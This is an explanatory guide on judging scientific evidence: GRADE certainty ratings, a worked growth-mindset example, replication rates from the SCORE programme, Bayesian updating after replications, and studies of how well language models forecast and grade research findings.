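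Later results fall between these. *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis* (Arienti, 2025) reports reliability of 0.49 to 0.70 for four analyses that each compared many treatments. The median time to grade one analysis ranged from under three hours to eight hours.

Some of the disagreement comes from vague instructions. Guyatt (2025), in *Why Core GRADE is needed*, acknowledges that guidance spread over 20 years of papers had become out of date and poorly organised. More explicit rules can help. Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026) wrote fixed decision rules for three of the five problems and compared the results with reviewers' consensus on 374 treatment comparisons. The overall grade matched in all 292 comparisons that had a single study, which were easy cases, and in 96% of the other 82. The GRADE working group has since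 published plans for automation in *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026).

Grades can be consistent and still predict poorly whether an estimate will hold up. In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) had pairs of researchers grade 160 bodies of evidence using a version of GRADE, then checked whether the estimates stayed stable as new studies appeared. Experts had expected at least 86% of high-grade estimates to remain stable, but only 71 to 76% did, depending on the definition. They had expected no more than 33% of estimates with the lowest grade to remain stable, but at least 54% did. Given one stable and one unstable estimate, a reader using the grades to pick the stable one would be right only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

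Stability is an imperfect test, because an estimate can stay the same when later studies repeat the same mistake. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat certainty grades as probabilities. They are more useful as summaries of known weaknesses, which readers can check and dispute.

### Worked example: growth mindset and school grades

Growth-mindset interventions teach students that they can develop their intelligence, often by comparing the brain to a muscle, in the hope that they will work harder and persist after failure. The idea became popular after a 2007 study of 91 seventh-graders, in which grades held steady in the treated group and fell in the control group. A trial would need about 3,100 students to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.10, so 91 were too few to detect an effect of that size reliably.

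Two meta-analyses in the same 2023 volume of *Psychological Bulletin* seemed to reach opposite conclusions. Macnamara and Burgoyne (2022), in *Do Growth Mindset Interventions Impact Students’ Academic Achievement?*, pooled 63 studies with 97,672 students. The average effect was d = 0.05 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.09), which was no longer significant after correcting for publication bias. In the six studies they rated best, the average was 0.02 (−0.06 to 0.10). Authors with a financial incentive to report success had published larger effects than others did. Macnamara and Burgoyne concluded that poor design, flawed reporting and bias probably explain the apparent benefits.

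*Growth mindset and socioeconomic inequality in academic achievement across seventy-three PISA countries* presents that analysis alongside one by Burnette and colleagues, who pooled 53 samples and were more positive. They found an effect of d = 0.14 for students whom the original researchers expected to benefit most, such as those with low grades, in programmes that schools delivered as intended. For other students the effect was 0.04. They predicted that a future intervention's effect would probably lie between −0.08 and 0.35. If true effects follow a bell curve, about one intervention in ten would lower grades.

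The best single study is *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement* (Yeager, Hanselman and colleagues, 2019). The researchers randomly assigned ninth-graders in a nationally representative sample of US schools to an online programme lasting less than an hour or to a control activity. They preregistered the analysis, and an independent company collected the data. Among 6,320 lower-achieving students in 65 schools, the programme raised average grades by 0.10 points on a four-point scale (0.04 to 0.16), or d = 0.11. The share with an average below 2.0 fell from an estimated 46% to 41%. The gains were larger in schools where other students tended to choose challenging work.

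These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. If the programme raised grades by 0.11 standard deviations in the lower-achieving half of students and did nothing for the rest, the average effect would be about 0.055, almost exactly what Macnamara and Burgoyne found across all studies. The dispute is mainly about whether this small average reflects a real benefit for some students or is a product of bias.

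More recent trials have had mixed results. *Perseverance in the classroom* (Foliano, Hoskins and Rolfe, 2026) reports a 100-school trial of an eight-week programme delivered by teachers in English primary schools. Pupils' beliefs changed a great deal, but their test scores did not improve, even among those eligible for free school meals. The design closely matches a trial that the Education Endowment Foundation reported in 2019, so an assistant should check whether the meta-analyses already include it. *The (Lack of) Efficacy of Social Belonging and Growth Mindset Interventions Among College Students* (Alam, Oreopoulos and Petronijevic, 2026) found no effect on grades among nearly 12,000 Canadian university students, which is only indirect evidence about schools. But a teacher-led programme for 1,996 American pupils in grades 6 and 7 raised struggling students' grades by 0.27 standard deviations.

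The table grades two versions of the claim.

| Step | The interventions raise students' grades on average | A short online programme raises lower-achieving American ninth-graders' grades |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High: randomised trials | High: randomised trials |
| Risk of bias | Down one: many trials had flaws in design or analysis | No change: preregistered analysis, teachers unaware of who was in which group |
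| Inconsistency | No change: the type of student explains some of the variation | No change: earlier online trials also found gains in this group |
| Indirectness | No change | No change |
| Imprecision | No change: the interval excludes zero | No change: the interval excludes zero |
| Publication bias | Down one: the effect is not significant after correction | No change: the main study was large and preregistered |
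| Certainty grade | Low | High that there is some gain |

Another careful grader could reach a different result for the average claim. In *A Spotlight on Bias in the Growth Mindset Intervention Literature*, Macnamara and Burgoyne (2024) stress that they tested 11 preregistered explanations for the variation, while Burnette and colleagues tested two. None of the theoretically meaningful explanations was significant. A grader persuaded by this would treat the variation as unexplained and lower the grade to very low. In *Why Meta-Analyses of Growth Mindset and Other Interventions Should Follow Best Practices*, Tipton, Bryan and colleagues (2023) argue that analysts should ask how much effects vary instead of whether there is an effect. Comparing the averages of whole studies can miss differences between students within them, so the lack of significant explanations is weak evidence that none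 exists. Still another grader might think that the flawed and missing trials reflect the same problem, lower the grade only once, and stop at moderate.

The grade for lower-achieving students depends on the smallest gain considered worthwhile. Scientific American's *Debate Arises over Teaching “Growth Mindsets” to Motivate Students* reports that some people question whether a gain of 0.1 grade points matters. If a school would ignore any gain below 0.05 points, the interval crosses that threshold, and the grade for a worthwhile gain falls to moderate. A sceptic could also lower the grade for risk of bias, because Carol Dweck, who co-wrote the study, co-founded a company that sells these interventions. Independent data collection and a separate blinded analysis make that reason less convincing here than in most of the literature.

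The same evidence gives high certainty that the average effect is not large. Yeager and colleagues call 0.20 standard deviations large for a school intervention, and the upper end of the interval from all 63 studies is 0.09. The suspected biases would mostly exaggerate the benefit, so correcting for them would lower the estimate. An assistant can therefore firmly reject the early promise of large gains while remaining unsure whether there is a small average gain.

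Whether schools should use the programmes is a separate question. Gazmuri (2025) reviewed the research and advised schools and governments against spending significant time or resources on them. A school could follow that advice and still try the online version, which takes less than an hour and costs little.

### A grading checklist

1. State the claim with its population, comparison and outcome. Decide whether it concerns any effect or one large enough to matter, and set the threshold before looking at the results.
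2. Find the most recent meta-analyses, the largest preregistered studies and anything newer. Check whether the newer studies are already in the meta-analyses.
3. For a claim about an effect, start at high for randomised trials and low for observational studies. For a descriptive claim, start at high if the samples are representative and the measures are sound.
4. Check for risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. Lower the grade by one or two levels for each serious problem, give the reason, and count each flaw only once.
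5. If the evidence is good but covers only some people or settings, narrow the claim before lowering the grade. Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026), in *CalBrief*, used this rule in a test of research summaries, where models tended to grade too cautiously.
6. Raise the grade for observational evidence only if the effect is large, it grows with the dose, or the likely biases would have hidden it.
7. Report the grade with the judgement most likely to change it, and keep any recommendation separate.

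## What replication research says about a published finding

GRADE works best on a body of evidence, but people often ask about a finding from a single study, such as a striking experiment with 120 students that nobody has repeated. An assistant can first look at how often similar published findings held up when researchers tested them again on new data, and how much the effects shrank. This track record gives a starting estimate, which the assistant can then adjust based on the details of the study.

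### From the 2015 psychology project to SCORE

The first well-known estimate came from psychology in 2015, when the Open Science Collaboration reported its attempts to replicate 100 studies that three prominent journals had published in 2008. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) recounts that 97% of the original studies had found significant effects, but only 36% of the replications did, and the replications' effects were about half as large on average. The Many Labs projects, which began in 2014, had many laboratories repeat the same small set of studies to see how much the results varied with the place and the participants. In a 2018 project, about 62% of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* replicated.

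Most of this work stayed within one discipline and used small samples of studies. SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, was much larger and broader. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme drew 3,900 papers at random from 62 journals, balanced by journal and by year from 2009 to 2018, and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. Selection from those 1,500 was not random, because a paper went forward only if a team with the right skills and resources took it on. Teams completed replications of 274 claims from 164 papers, and psychology's share rose from 25% of the eligible papers to 35% of the completed ones.

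The replicators used the original materials where they could and preregistered their plans. Independent reviewers, and an original author if one agreed, checked the plans first. The teams collected new data for 98 papers, and for 66 they found existing data that the original researchers had not used. The typical replication had 99.6% power to detect an effect as large as the original.

Of the 164 papers, 49.3% replicated (95% interval 43.8 to 54.7%), meaning the new result was significant and showed the same pattern. About 40% showed no significant effect, and about 10% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. For two groups of equal size, this is equivalent to a drop from about d = 0.52 to d = 0.20, or from a 64% to a 56% probability of superiority.

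| Field | Papers | Replicated | Median r, original | Median r, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Education | 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The difference between the replication rates in economics and psychology could be due to chance, so an assistant has little reason to trust a paper more because it is in economics rather than psychology.

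Some shrinkage was inevitable, because SCORE tested only positive results, which luck tends to inflate. Shrinkage also depended on whether teams collected new data or used existing data. With new data, the median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11. With existing data, it fell only from 0.13 to 0.10, mostly because the original estimates were smaller. For a single experiment with a large published effect, a reasonable first guess is that a replication would find two-fifths of that effect. This is only a guess, because the median combines effects that vanished with effects that stayed close to their original size.

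An assistant that finds both an original study and its replication should not simply average their results. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, combined the results of each original study and its replication in SCORE, using methods that correct for bias in the original. The combined estimates were much closer to the replication results.

### What counts as a success

The 49.3% figure depends on one definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The table shows the rates for five of them, each calculated for the papers to which that definition could apply.

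| The replication succeeds if | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The two studies combined show a significant effect in the original direction | 74.8% |
| It does not rule out an effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | 69% |
| It is significant and shows the original pattern | 49.3% |
| Its estimate falls within the original study's 95% interval | 39% |
| The original estimate falls within its own 95% interval | 28.6% |

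The most generous criterion includes the original data, which were positive in every case, so a success is more likely. The strictest counts a replication as a failure even if it finds a real effect, when that effect is smaller or larger than first reported. Suppose a study reports r = 0.30 and a big replication finds 0.15, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.20. The replication confirms the relationship but also shows that the original figure was too high. An assistant should report both facts instead of choosing between "replicated" and "failed to replicate".

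The data often can't show whether a replication succeeded or failed. In simulations based on SCORE's sample sizes, López-Nicolás found that none of the methods tested could reliably tell the two apart using one original study and one typical replication.

### Reproducibility and robustness

A result can also fail before anyone collects new data. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, sought the data behind 600 papers and could get them from the authors for only about 24%. They repeated the original analyses where they had the data or could rebuild them from public sources. They counted a result as an approximate match if every statistic came within 15% of the published one and every p-value within 0.05.

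The Center for Open Science tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers and reports that 54% matched precisely and 74% matched at least approximately. When authors had shared both data and code, 91% matched at least approximately, compared with 38% when analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Many of those failures may reflect incomplete descriptions of the method rather than wrong results. For most papers nobody could run this check, so an assistant should not assume that a published number has been reproduced.

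In SCORE's robustness test, at least five analysts reanalysed the data from each paper, using methods they chose themselves. Aczel and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* that only 34% of these analyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect, and only 57% came within 0.2. The original conclusion was not supported in 26% of the analyses. Nearly all of these found no effect or were inconclusive, and only 2% of all analyses pointed the other way.

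A paper's result on one of the three tests is a poor guide to its results on the other two. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues report pairwise correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, although the way SCORE chose papers for the robustness test probably distorted one of them. Education had the highest replication rate and the lowest reproducibility (25%), while economics had the lowest replication rate and nearly the highest reproducibility (70%). These field estimates are imprecise, but an assistant that knows a paper's code runs correctly still has little evidence about whether the finding would hold in new data.

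### Updating after a replication

Bayes' rule shows how far a replication should move an estimate. Let π be the probability, before the replication, that the effect is real. Let w be the replication's power, and let f be the chance of a significant result in the original direction if there is no effect. With the usual two-sided 5% threshold, f is 2.5%. The updated probabilities are:

after a success: πw / [πw + (1 − π)f]

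after a failure: π(1 − w) / [π(1 − w) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

If a published finding has a 50% chance of being real, and a replication has 90% power and a 2.5% false positive rate, the probability of detecting a real effect is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the probability of a false positive is 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.0125. A successful replication therefore raises the chance that the finding is real to 0.45/0.4625, or about 97%. The probability of missing a real effect is 0.05 and the probability of a correct negative is 0.4875, so a failed replication lowers that chance to 0.05/0.5375, or about 9%.

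| Power if the effect is real | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 9% |
| 50% | 95% | 34% |
| 37% | 94% | 39% |

Statistical power matters a great deal when a replication fails. At 50% power, a failure still leaves a one-in-three chance that the effect exists. Power matters little when a replication succeeds, because a false positive in the same direction as the original finding is rare.

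The last row describes a common problem, which arises because replicators usually calculate power from the published effect size. If they plan for 90% power and the true effect is half as large as published, the real power is only about 37%. Under the same condition, SCORE's power would drop from 99.6% to about 64%. A failed replication in such a study is good evidence against the published effect size but much weaker evidence that there is no effect.

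The effect of a failed replication also depends on the starting probability. If earlier research had already put the probability at 80%, a failure with 50% power would lower it only to 67%. One failure and one success, each with 50% power, would together raise the probability from 50% to 91%, which may surprise people who would call that record "mixed". This calculation assumes that both results became public. If successes are easier to publish, the success should count for less.

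The 2.5% is also optimistic. If chance were the only cause of significant results in the wrong direction, they should have appeared in no more than about four of SCORE's 164 papers, but they appeared in 16. Some effects may differ in direction between settings, and in large observational datasets a small confound can produce a significant correlation in either direction. If f were 10%, a success at 90% power would raise the estimate from 50% to 90% instead of 97%.

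A failed replication can have other causes that the formula leaves out. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A replicator years later has to decide whether to use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country, and the wrong choice could hide a real effect. Replicators can also make mistakes. These possibilities justify caution after one failure, but they become less convincing as explanations when failures accumulate across different teams and settings.

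Nor does a success show that the original interpretation was right, since the replication may share the original study's confounds.

### Why a replication rate is not the share of true findings

It is tempting to read SCORE's result as "half of social science is false". The replication rate R depends on the share of real effects, on power and on false positives:

R = πw + (1 − π)f

With R at 49.3% and f at 2.5%, very different values of π fit:

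| Average power for real effects | Share of findings that are real |
|---|---|
| 90% | 53% |
| 64% | 76% |
| 50% | 99% |

If real effects are much smaller than published, almost all the findings could still be right that there is an effect in the stated direction. But anyone who relied on the published sizes would have greatly overestimated the effects.

Researchers have explained the older data in opposite ways. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) shows that the 36% replication rate in the 2015 project would be expected if only 10% of the hypotheses psychologists tested were true, the original studies had 35% power and the replications had 75%. On those assumptions, about 44% of the significant original findings were true. But nobody can observe the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and the paper acknowledges that the match is a consistency check rather than independent confirmation.

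Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, use the spread of published results to estimate the size of true effects. In experimental economics, they estimate a 16% chance that a finding with p = 0.05 has an effect close to zero. A replication of the same size would lower this to 2% if it succeeded and raise it to 21% if it failed. Replications there fail more because of low power than because the original findings are false. For the experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, the same method gives a 76% chance of a near-zero effect, which rises to 82% after a failed replication and falls to 21% after a successful one. The share of real effects therefore seems to vary a lot between literatures, and it can't be inferred from a single replication rate.

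Buzbas and Devezer (2026) argue in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* that yes-or-no verdicts from single replications cannot establish a replication crisis. Suppose teams test 100 findings once each and 50 replicate. Every finding may have had a 50% chance of replicating, or half may always replicate and half never. One verdict per finding cannot distinguish these cases, and replications always differ somewhat from the original study. This is a good reason not to sort findings into "replicable" and "not replicable" after one attempt, but it is a weaker objection to using 49% as a starting estimate. When an assistant knows only that a claim resembles those in SCORE's sample, the sample's average is the best forecast available, even if the true chances vary widely between findings.

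### What should move the starting estimate

An assistant usually knows more than that. The p-value is the easiest detail to use. Vu and Faridani estimated the chance that a finding would replicate in a study of the same size as the original:

| Original p-value | Economics experiments | Psychology | Experiments in *Nature* and *Science* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 37% | 23% |
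| 0.005 | 46% | 44% | 33% |

To have an 80% chance of replicating, a finding needed a p-value of about 0.0001 or less. A finding with p = 0.05 was only 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to replicate than one with p = 0.10, though researchers often treat the first as a discovery and the second as a hint. These chances are lower than SCORE's 49% partly because SCORE's replications were larger than the original studies, with a median sample of 545 compared with 206.

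Publication bias does not change these chances if journals select on the p-value alone. It affects how many findings with p = 0.05 get published, but not what share of them would replicate. The model leaves out other problems, such as selective reporting. If researchers tried 20 analyses and reported only the one that gave p = 0.04, their finding deserves a lower estimate than the table gives.

Sample size is the next thing to check. In the larger economics literatures that Vu and Faridani examined, a finding with p = 0.05 had a 34% chance of replicating if it came from a randomised trial and a 43 to 50% chance if it came from a natural experiment or similar design. Differences in sample size explained most of the variation between literatures. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, found that simple main effects replicated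 more often than interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

Preregistration should raise the estimate if the published analysis follows the plan, and so should independent studies that point the same way. The estimate should be well below 49% for a surprising interaction in 80 students with p = 0.04, and around 80% or higher for a preregistered main effect in several thousand people with p below 0.0001. Most other signs of quality are weak guides. The median absolute correlation between the credibility indicators that Abatayo and colleagues examined and the three repeatability measures was only 0.08.

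People who read a paper can predict whether its finding will replicate somewhat better than a coin flip. SCORE collected forecasts for 3,000 papers in two ways. In Replication Markets, participants answered surveys and traded assets whose value depended on the outcome, so the price served as a forecast. In repliCATS, small groups discussed each claim before the organisers combined their estimates. Mody and colleagues checked the forecasts against 37 replications in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*. By the best metric, Replication Markets classified 76% correctly and repliCATS 78%, while the median figures were 73% and 68%. With only 37 outcomes, the margin of error around a figure like 76% is about 14 points either way, so the two methods may be equally good. SCORE's automated forecasts were less reliable.

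Forecasters also tend to overestimate how many findings will replicate. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* describes earlier forecasts that averaged about 10 percentage points above the observed replication rates. Vu and Faridani compared prediction markets with their own model on 70 older replications. The markets had a Brier score of 0.220, where lower is better, and the model scored 0.216, although it used little more than the original test statistics. On the psychology studies both scored 0.243, barely better than answering 50% every time. An assistant that reads a paper closely may still improve on the base rate, but it should distrust any forecast near 0 or 100% that rests mainly on how plausible the finding sounds.

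### Findings published since 2018

SCORE covers papers published over a ten-year period ending in 2018. Many journals have since tightened their rules on sharing data and code, but the Center for Open Science says only that the reforms "might" have raised repeatability. Within the ten years, the replication rate did not change significantly with the year of publication, but 164 papers are too few to rule out a moderate trend.

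Miske and colleagues found that newer papers were more likely to come with data and code, but among the papers they could test, newer ones were no more likely to reproduce. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) covers 64 articles that one leading psychology journal published in 2024 and 2025. Starting from the authors' final dataset, teams fully reproduced 58% of the articles and failed completely with 9%. Starting from the raw data, they fully reproduced 28% and failed with 37%. So even recent papers in a journal that takes these checks seriously often leave out steps between the raw data and the result. These checks do not show whether the findings would hold in new samples.

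An assistant may come across a 2023 study that the Center for Open Science presented as a proof of concept that larger samples, preregistration and open materials can raise replicability. The journal retracted the study in 2024, but praise for it is still easier to find than the retraction. Until researchers replicate a broad sample of newer papers, an assistant should give a recent study credit for a large sample or a preregistration that it followed, but not for being recent.

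## How well language models judge evidence

An assistant can roughly estimate whether a finding will replicate from its p-value and sample size, without knowing anything about the subject. A language model's own judgement is worth reporting only if it improves on these simple rules and the model's stated confidence matches that judgement. Researchers have tested how well models forecast replications and unpublished experimental results, and how well they grade existing evidence. The best recent models forecast new experiments fairly well, but there is much less evidence that they can grade existing research.

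### Forecasting replications

SCORE commissioned three automated forecasting systems alongside its human forecasters, and none was consistently effective. According to *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, the systems matched the spread of expert opinion modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from those that did not. That may be partly because their developers designed them to predict what experts would say and had few replication outcomes to work with.

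One of the systems was a prediction market with software traders instead of people. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a market works. Each trader represents one study that researchers have already tried to replicate. If the study replicated, the trader buys "will replicate" contracts on new claims that resemble it. If it didn't, the trader buys "will not replicate" contracts. The software measures resemblance on 41 features, including the reported statistics, the authors, the journal and the funding. The traders learned from 402 replications, of which 252 were in psychology and only five in education. In most fields, markets that also included people did at least as well as the software-only markets, but this is weak evidence because each field had only five test claims.

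A system trained on a few hundred studies may do badly on literatures outside its training data. AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* raises this objection to an earlier model, whose developers trained it on 388 papers and then applied it to more than 14,000 from very different journals and subfields.

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) was open to any team with an automated method. Teams received the text of each claim, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They returned a probability that the claim would replicate. In the first two rounds the claims came from SCORE, which had not yet published the replication outcomes. The third round used claims from a separate project on health behaviour.

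| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims with outcomes | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate, highest-rated fifth and lowest-rated fifth | 4 points apart | 78% and 33% | 61% and 29% |

In Round 1, every team did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, though better than random numbers, which score 0.33 on average. The Center then released the Round 1 outcomes as training data, and in Round 2 every team beat the constant forecast. *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2* also reports how often a model rated a claim that replicated above one that did not. The median rose from 53% in Round 1 to 66% in Round 2.

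Performance became more uneven in Round 3. To see why, it helps to split the Brier score into three parts:

B = r(1 − r) − resolution + miscalibration

Here r is the share of claims that replicated. Resolution measures how much replication rates differ between claims with high and low forecasts, and miscalibration measures how far the forecasts are from those rates. The first part was about 0.25 in every round, so Round 3 was no harder in that respect. The Center for Open Science attributes the decline to slightly lower resolution and, probably more important, worse calibration. The claims with the highest forecasts replicated much less often than predicted. The Center suggests that teams had become used to replication rates about ten percentage points higher. But raising calibrated forecasts by ten points adds only 0.01 to the Brier score, so this could explain only a small part of any large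 error. The new subject matter may also have contributed. Chance is a real possibility too, because there were only 41 claims, and a fifth of them is about eight.

The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before it considers automated prediction a viable way to evaluate research. A calibrated forecaster who gave half the claims a 72% chance and the other half a 28% chance would score about 0.20, and the less likely outcome would still occur for about 28% of the claims in each half.

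The published results probably slightly overstate how well the entries did. In the first round, teams could submit up to three sets of forecasts, and the Center compares teams using each one's best set. A constant forecast of 50% is also an easy benchmark to beat. Nobody has reported how well Vu and Faridani's p-value formula would do on the challenge claims, so it is unclear whether the entries' forecasts reflect anything beyond the p-values.

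It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from language models. The Center allowed language models, agents built on them and ordinary machine learning, but its results do not separate the entries by method. It promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026 but does not seem to have published one by early December. For now, an automated replication score is a reason to adjust the base rate moderately, mainly for claims like those the system learned from.

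### Forecasting new experiments

Researchers can also forecast a result by having a language model simulate the participants. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this on 70 preregistered survey experiments with 119,330 participants in nationally representative American samples. They prompted GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond to the material in each condition, then compared the simulated responses between conditions to predict 469 effects.

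The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work, reports a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects. In 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

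The model also systematically overestimated effect sizes. A correlation does not show this error, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. An assistant could therefore use such a simulation to guess which of two messages will persuade more people, but not how many people either will persuade.

Simulated participants have worked less well elsewhere. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* describes them as sometimes close to human behaviour but unreliable. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simulated participants could detect findings that would not replicate, but on only 14 studies. Nine of the 14 had replicated, so always predicting replication would have been right 64% of the time.

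In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) instead asked models directly for the size of each effect. Vivalt collected the public plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised trials, whose results first appeared in 2026. Each model received a study's plan and a question, such as how much a treatment would change the probability of a purchase. The model had no internet access and gave an average forecast and a range. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

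The table shows the average squared error on the 862 questions from 21 papers released from May onwards, the only papers recent enough to test GPT-6 Astra on. Errors are in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0400 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 |
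| Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 39% lower than the better benchmark's. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for the benchmark. Vivalt also compares these results with an older collection of development studies. In that collection, predicting each study's result from a meta-analysis of the other studies on the same question gave a median error of 0.093. This comparison is rougher because the two collections cover different interventions.

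These errors are small partly because the effects are small. An error of 0.053 is about the size of the average effect of growth-mindset programmes in Macnamara and Burgoyne's meta-analysis, so even a forecast this accurate could not show whether those programmes work.

The models were also fairly good at stating their uncertainty. Vivalt asked them for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it 75 to 83% of the time, and only GPT-5.1, at 65%, was clearly overconfident. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so the ranges helped identify which results were hard to predict. This is the best evidence so far that a model's stated uncertainty about a social science result can be worth passing on to a user.

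The sample may make forecasting look easier than it is. Vivalt started with 14,103 questions, most of which could not be matched to a unique result in the papers. Vivalt also chose studies with detailed plans, and forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer. A user who asks about a vaguely described programme gives the model much less information.

### When a model may remember the answer

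A model can appear to forecast a result that was in its training data. Suppose a model has memorized the outcomes of 30% of the claims in a replication test and assigns a probability of 50% to all the others. Its Brier score would be 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175, well below the Center's target, even if it had no ability to judge a new claim. Famous replications, such as the 2015 psychology project, are poor test material because articles about them have been online for years.

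Testing models on unpublished outcomes is the best protection against memorized results, so the first two rounds of the challenge are more informative than a test on old replications. When results are public, researchers have to rely on the model's training cut-off date. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that correlations remained high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's cut-off date, which makes memory an unlikely explanation for most of GPT-4's success.

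Cut-off dates are not enough, because economists often present results long before they release a paper. Vivalt therefore searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts, companion papers and news reports, and excluded papers that had any. Vivalt also asked the models to report whether they recalled a result. They flagged none in the remaining papers but some in the excluded ones, which suggests that early disclosure is a real concern.

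Vivalt then removed the papers that each model had forecast most accurately, since any leaked results would mostly be among them. With about half the papers removed, every model still beat the average-effect benchmark. A small leak could have improved the scores, but it is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

Users who ask about a famous failed replication are better off if the model can recall it. But recall is a problem for testing, because good answers about famous findings do not show that the model can judge obscure ones.

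### Grading existing evidence

A model could also contain information about the strength of evidence that does not appear in its answers. Tayebi Arasteh looked for such information in 22 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, all of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and inspect them. Tayebi Arasteh ran clinical claims through each model, recorded its activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text), and trained a simple classifier to predict each claim's evidence grade from them. Separately, each model was asked to grade the evidence for each claim as high, moderate, low or very low.

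The classifier chose the right grade 47% of the time in the median model. The models' stated grades were right 22% of the time, slightly worse than the 25% expected from random guessing. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt made little difference. Without examples, six of the 22 models gave almost everything the same grade or ignored the format, and the study left them out of that comparison.

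There is only weak evidence that the models judge evidence soundly but fail to report their judgement. The information in their activations was largely about wording, and it did not carry over to other topics or grading systems. The smallest model gave the best results, which would be odd if the classifier were detecting an understanding of evidence. The classifier was right 47% of the time, but answering "low" for every test claim would have been right 48.5% of the time. It could distinguish a claim with a given grade from one without it about 72% of the time, so it did detect a real difference, but that difference may be little more than the way different kinds of claim are phrased.

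The grades are also a problem. About 96% of the graded claims were findings from single trials, which the study graded automatically by how the trials' risk-of-bias scores ranked against each other. A sentence reporting that a drug reduced pain seldom shows how well the researchers ran the trial, so an expert would struggle to grade it too. The result is a good reason to distrust a small open-weight model's grade for a claim presented alone, but it is weak evidence about how well a stronger model would grade the trials after reading the trial reports.

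In the test on IPCC conclusions, Lu compared how well older models identified the panel's confidence levels with and without the evidence. In one condition, Lu gave the models the passage of the report that led up to the conclusion. In the other, Lu gave them only the conclusion, its location in the report and the definitions of low, medium and high confidence.

| | With the evidence | Without the evidence |
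|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% correct | 57% correct |
| o3-mini | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 41% |
| Always answering "high" | 55% | 55% |

The report was probably in the training data of all three models, but they did better when given the evidence, so they were not relying entirely on memory. Even then, they did only modestly better than if they had always answered "high". The task was also easier than grading the original papers, because the passages were summaries by climate scientists who had already weighed the studies and often signalled their doubts.

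Fu and colleagues came closer to that harder task by giving models sets of related papers, though the papers were about AI research. Human graders had rated the support for 96 conclusions as moderate or weak. Kimi-K2.6 matched 66 of these ratings, GLM-5.1 matched 62 and Qwen3-32B matched 61. Always answering "moderate" would also have matched 61. So these models showed little or no skill at telling moderate from weak support, although 96 conclusions are too few to rule out a modest ability.

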